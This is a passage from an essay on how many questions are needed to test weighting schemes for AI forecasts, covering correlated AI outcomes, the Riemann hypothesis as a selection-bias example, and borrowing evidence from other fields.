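
Todd comes closest to recording a weighting. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or fall back to the older, slower one, and his forecasts were often about halfway between the two. This amounts to weighting two reference classes roughly equally, though he described it only after seeing the results.

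A tester could still apply weighting schemes to these old questions without the forecasters' notes. But anyone building the reference classes now knows how fast AI improved, and a language model may have been trained on the scores.

### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions depends on how much the schemes' scores differ and how noisy the difference is. Let δ be the true average difference in Brier score and *s* the standard deviation of the difference from question to question. The usual formula is

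number of questions = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / δ)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of finding a real one. With δ at 0.01 and *s* at 0.1, the test needs 28², or 784, independent questions.

Those values are realistic. They describe questions with a true probability of 50%, where one scheme forecasts exactly 50% and the other is ten percentage points off. Many schemes differ by less. With the 660 questions calculated for the first worked example, the better scheme's advantage would be only twice its standard error, and a test would miss it about half the time.

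The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in clusters of *c* questions, and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (c − 1) × ρ

With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, and the test needs about 2,900 questions. Adding more questions to each cluster helps less and less. The test needs at least 784 × 0.3, or about 235, separate clusters, however many questions each contains.

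These are the smallest differences that tests of various sizes could reliably detect:

| Questions | If independent | In clusters of ten, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (the 2025 survey) | 0.089 | 0.170 |
| 64 (Metaculus, yes-or-no) | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| 152 (Metaculus, all) | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| 784 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 2,900 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

By this standard, the gap of 0.025 between Metaculus's two forecasts on yes-or-no questions is too small for 64 questions to confirm.

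Small gaps are just as hard to confirm on other subjects. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). If that gap is real and the noise stays the same, a test would need nearly 600 times as many questions to reach a p-value of 0.05.

AI has too few separate outcomes for testing a weighting scheme, although writing enough questions is no longer difficult in general. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automatically generates and updates a set of 1,000 questions.

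### Why AI forecasts miss together

AI companies test each new model on many benchmarks at once. If a new training method makes models better at reasoning, scores can rise in mathematics, coding and computer use within the same few months, and revenue may follow. Epoch AI found that scores on the survey's five benchmarks were quite correlated and suggested they may reflect a single underlying capability.

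How strongly the tournament's four AI results favor the experts over the superforecasters depends on whether the results are independent. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, and multiplying the experts' gives about 1 in 500. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts would fit them about 65 times as well. But if one surge in AI progress produced all four, they amount to roughly one observation, and the experts' probability on any single question was only two to four times as high.

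Comparing weighting schemes question by question doesn't remove the effect of a surge in AI progress, because schemes differ in how much weight they give to the recent, faster trend. If the slow trend points to a benchmark score of 20% and the fast one to 80%, equal weights give a forecast of 50%, which will miss by 30 points whichever trend continues. A scheme that gave more weight to the trend that continued will do better on nearly every benchmark that year. Fifty benchmarks would show which trend continued but add hardly any evidence about whether equal weights were reasonable beforehand.

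If all the AI questions that resolve in one year form a single cluster with a correlation of 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.01 would require at least 235 years of questions.

That is too pessimistic for a varied set of questions, because AI outcomes don't all move together. The 2025 survey's forecasters overestimated the top score on one coding benchmark, predicting 88% when the best model reached 80.9%. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, and the figure was about 0.6%. Metaculus's AI questions cover laws, company strategy and export bans as well as capabilities. A test could get more independent outcomes from such questions, but they provide less evidence about when AGI will arrive.

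### A proof after 166 years

Famous open problems seem to offer a clean test, because mathematicians usually agree on whether a problem has been solved. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and had gone 166 full years without a proof by the end of 2025. After *n* years without a proof, Laplace's rule gives the next year a chance of 1/(n + 2), so the forecast for 2026 was 1/168, or 0.6%. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified it as correct.

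The rule's Brier score on this question is 0.99, almost the worst possible. But anyone who chooses the Riemann hypothesis as the example in December 2026 does so because someone proved it. If 168 open problems each have a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, the rule predicts about one solution a year, and a tester who looks only at the solved problem will always find that the rule gave it 0.6%. If testers scored only solved problems, the best rule would be to forecast 100% for every problem every year.

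Different weights would not have helped either. Davidson's class of notable conjectures has a base rate of about 1/170 a year, or 0.6%, the same as the hypothesis's own record, so any average of the two gives the same forecast. A forecaster needed another class, such as AI's progress on hard mathematics, but even that didn't point clearly to a proof. Todd, who was following the benchmarks, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by December 2027, partly because he doubted that success on problems with known answers would lead to new insights. The median estimate in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054.

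A fairer test would fix a list of open problems before anyone knew which would be solved, then score the forecast for every one, including those still open. The Millennium Prize Problems are a small list of this kind. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven in 2000, and six were still open in 2025. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters, collected in August and September 2025, of the chance that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one.

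AI has since solved one of the six, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd writes that AI also seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, in September 2026, but that formal validation could take several years. A committee of physicists and mathematicians accepted OpenAI's proof of half of a third, on quantum Yang–Mills theory, so the test would need a rule for partial solutions.

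If six problems each have a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, the average is 0.036 solutions a year. If they were independent, at least one would be solved in about 3.5% of years, and two or more would be solved in the same year about once in 1,900 years. A shared cause would make two or more in one year more likely, but the chance could not exceed 1.8% without raising the average above 0.036. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis picked out by itself, the complete list is therefore evidence that 0.6% was too low for 2026. The evidence is much stronger if the Navier–Stokes solution holds up. Some selection remains, since a critic of the rule could now pick this list over others where AI did less well.

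A longer list of problems would help, provided it was finalized in 2025. Todd cites hundreds of other important problems that AI had solved by October 2026, but we can't interpret that count without knowing how many problems were open. At a rate of 0.6% a year, 300 solutions would be normal if there were 50,000 open problems, but far more than the six expected if there were 1,000.

Even hundreds of solutions on such a list might come from the same few AI systems. They would show that the old rate no longer applied in 2026, but they would give much less evidence about how to weight an old rate against a new trend the next time the two disagree.

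### Borrowing evidence from other questions

Because there are so few independent AI outcomes, a tester has to use evidence from elsewhere, such as past technologies. Hindcasts of technology costs already cover dozens of cases over several decades. Forecasting these costs poses much the same problem as forecasting AI, because a forecaster has to weight a technology's own record against the record of many others. Davidson's most informative reference class also consists of ambitious technologies.

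Some results from other fields should carry over to AI questions because they follow from arithmetic. In any field, estimated weights are noisy when the record is short, and two classes built on the same feature count it twice. The best numerical weights may not carry over, because they can differ between fields. Suppose the best weight on a field's own trend averages 0.4 across 20 fields, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Tests in those fields could estimate the average to within about 0.045. The best weight for AI would still typically differ from that average by about 0.2, and testing more fields would not shrink that gap.

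There is also little evidence so far that any one scheme works best everywhere. Loose classes did best for company growth and narrower ones for construction projects, although the two tests used different scores. The databases of technology costs also leave out projects that took centuries or failed, and AGI may belong with those.

Large sets of general questions have the same weakness. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. A weighting scheme tuned on elections and share prices would face the same problem.

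Benchmark trends are closer to the subject. They are numerical and resolve within months, and the 2025 survey shows that people can sometimes forecast them well. But even a scheme that predicted benchmark scores perfectly would not show how benchmarks relate to AGI. In that survey, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI because one considers benchmarks a poor guide to useful work. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, uses tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike most real research.

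Short-range questions about AI's wider effects might narrow that gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds about AI catastrophe by 2100. The two sides put that risk at 20% and 0.12%. If such questions exist, a weighting scheme's record on them should be some evidence of how good its long-range forecasts are.

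There is little evidence that short-range forecasting skill carries over to long-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on long-term risks, so picking the forecasters with the best short-range records would not have settled who was right about those risks. Short-range skill may still help at long range, but nobody can score the long-range forecasts because their outcomes are unknown. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the field as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

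The best weights may also change with the horizon. A scheme that puts most of its weight on AI's recent trend will do well at both one year and ten years if the trend lasts. But if the trend has a 10% chance of breaking in any year, it has a 90% chance of lasting one year and only a 35% chance of lasting ten. Weights chosen using one-year questions would then rely too heavily on the recent trend for AGI forecasts.

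The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and domain experts gave it 9%.
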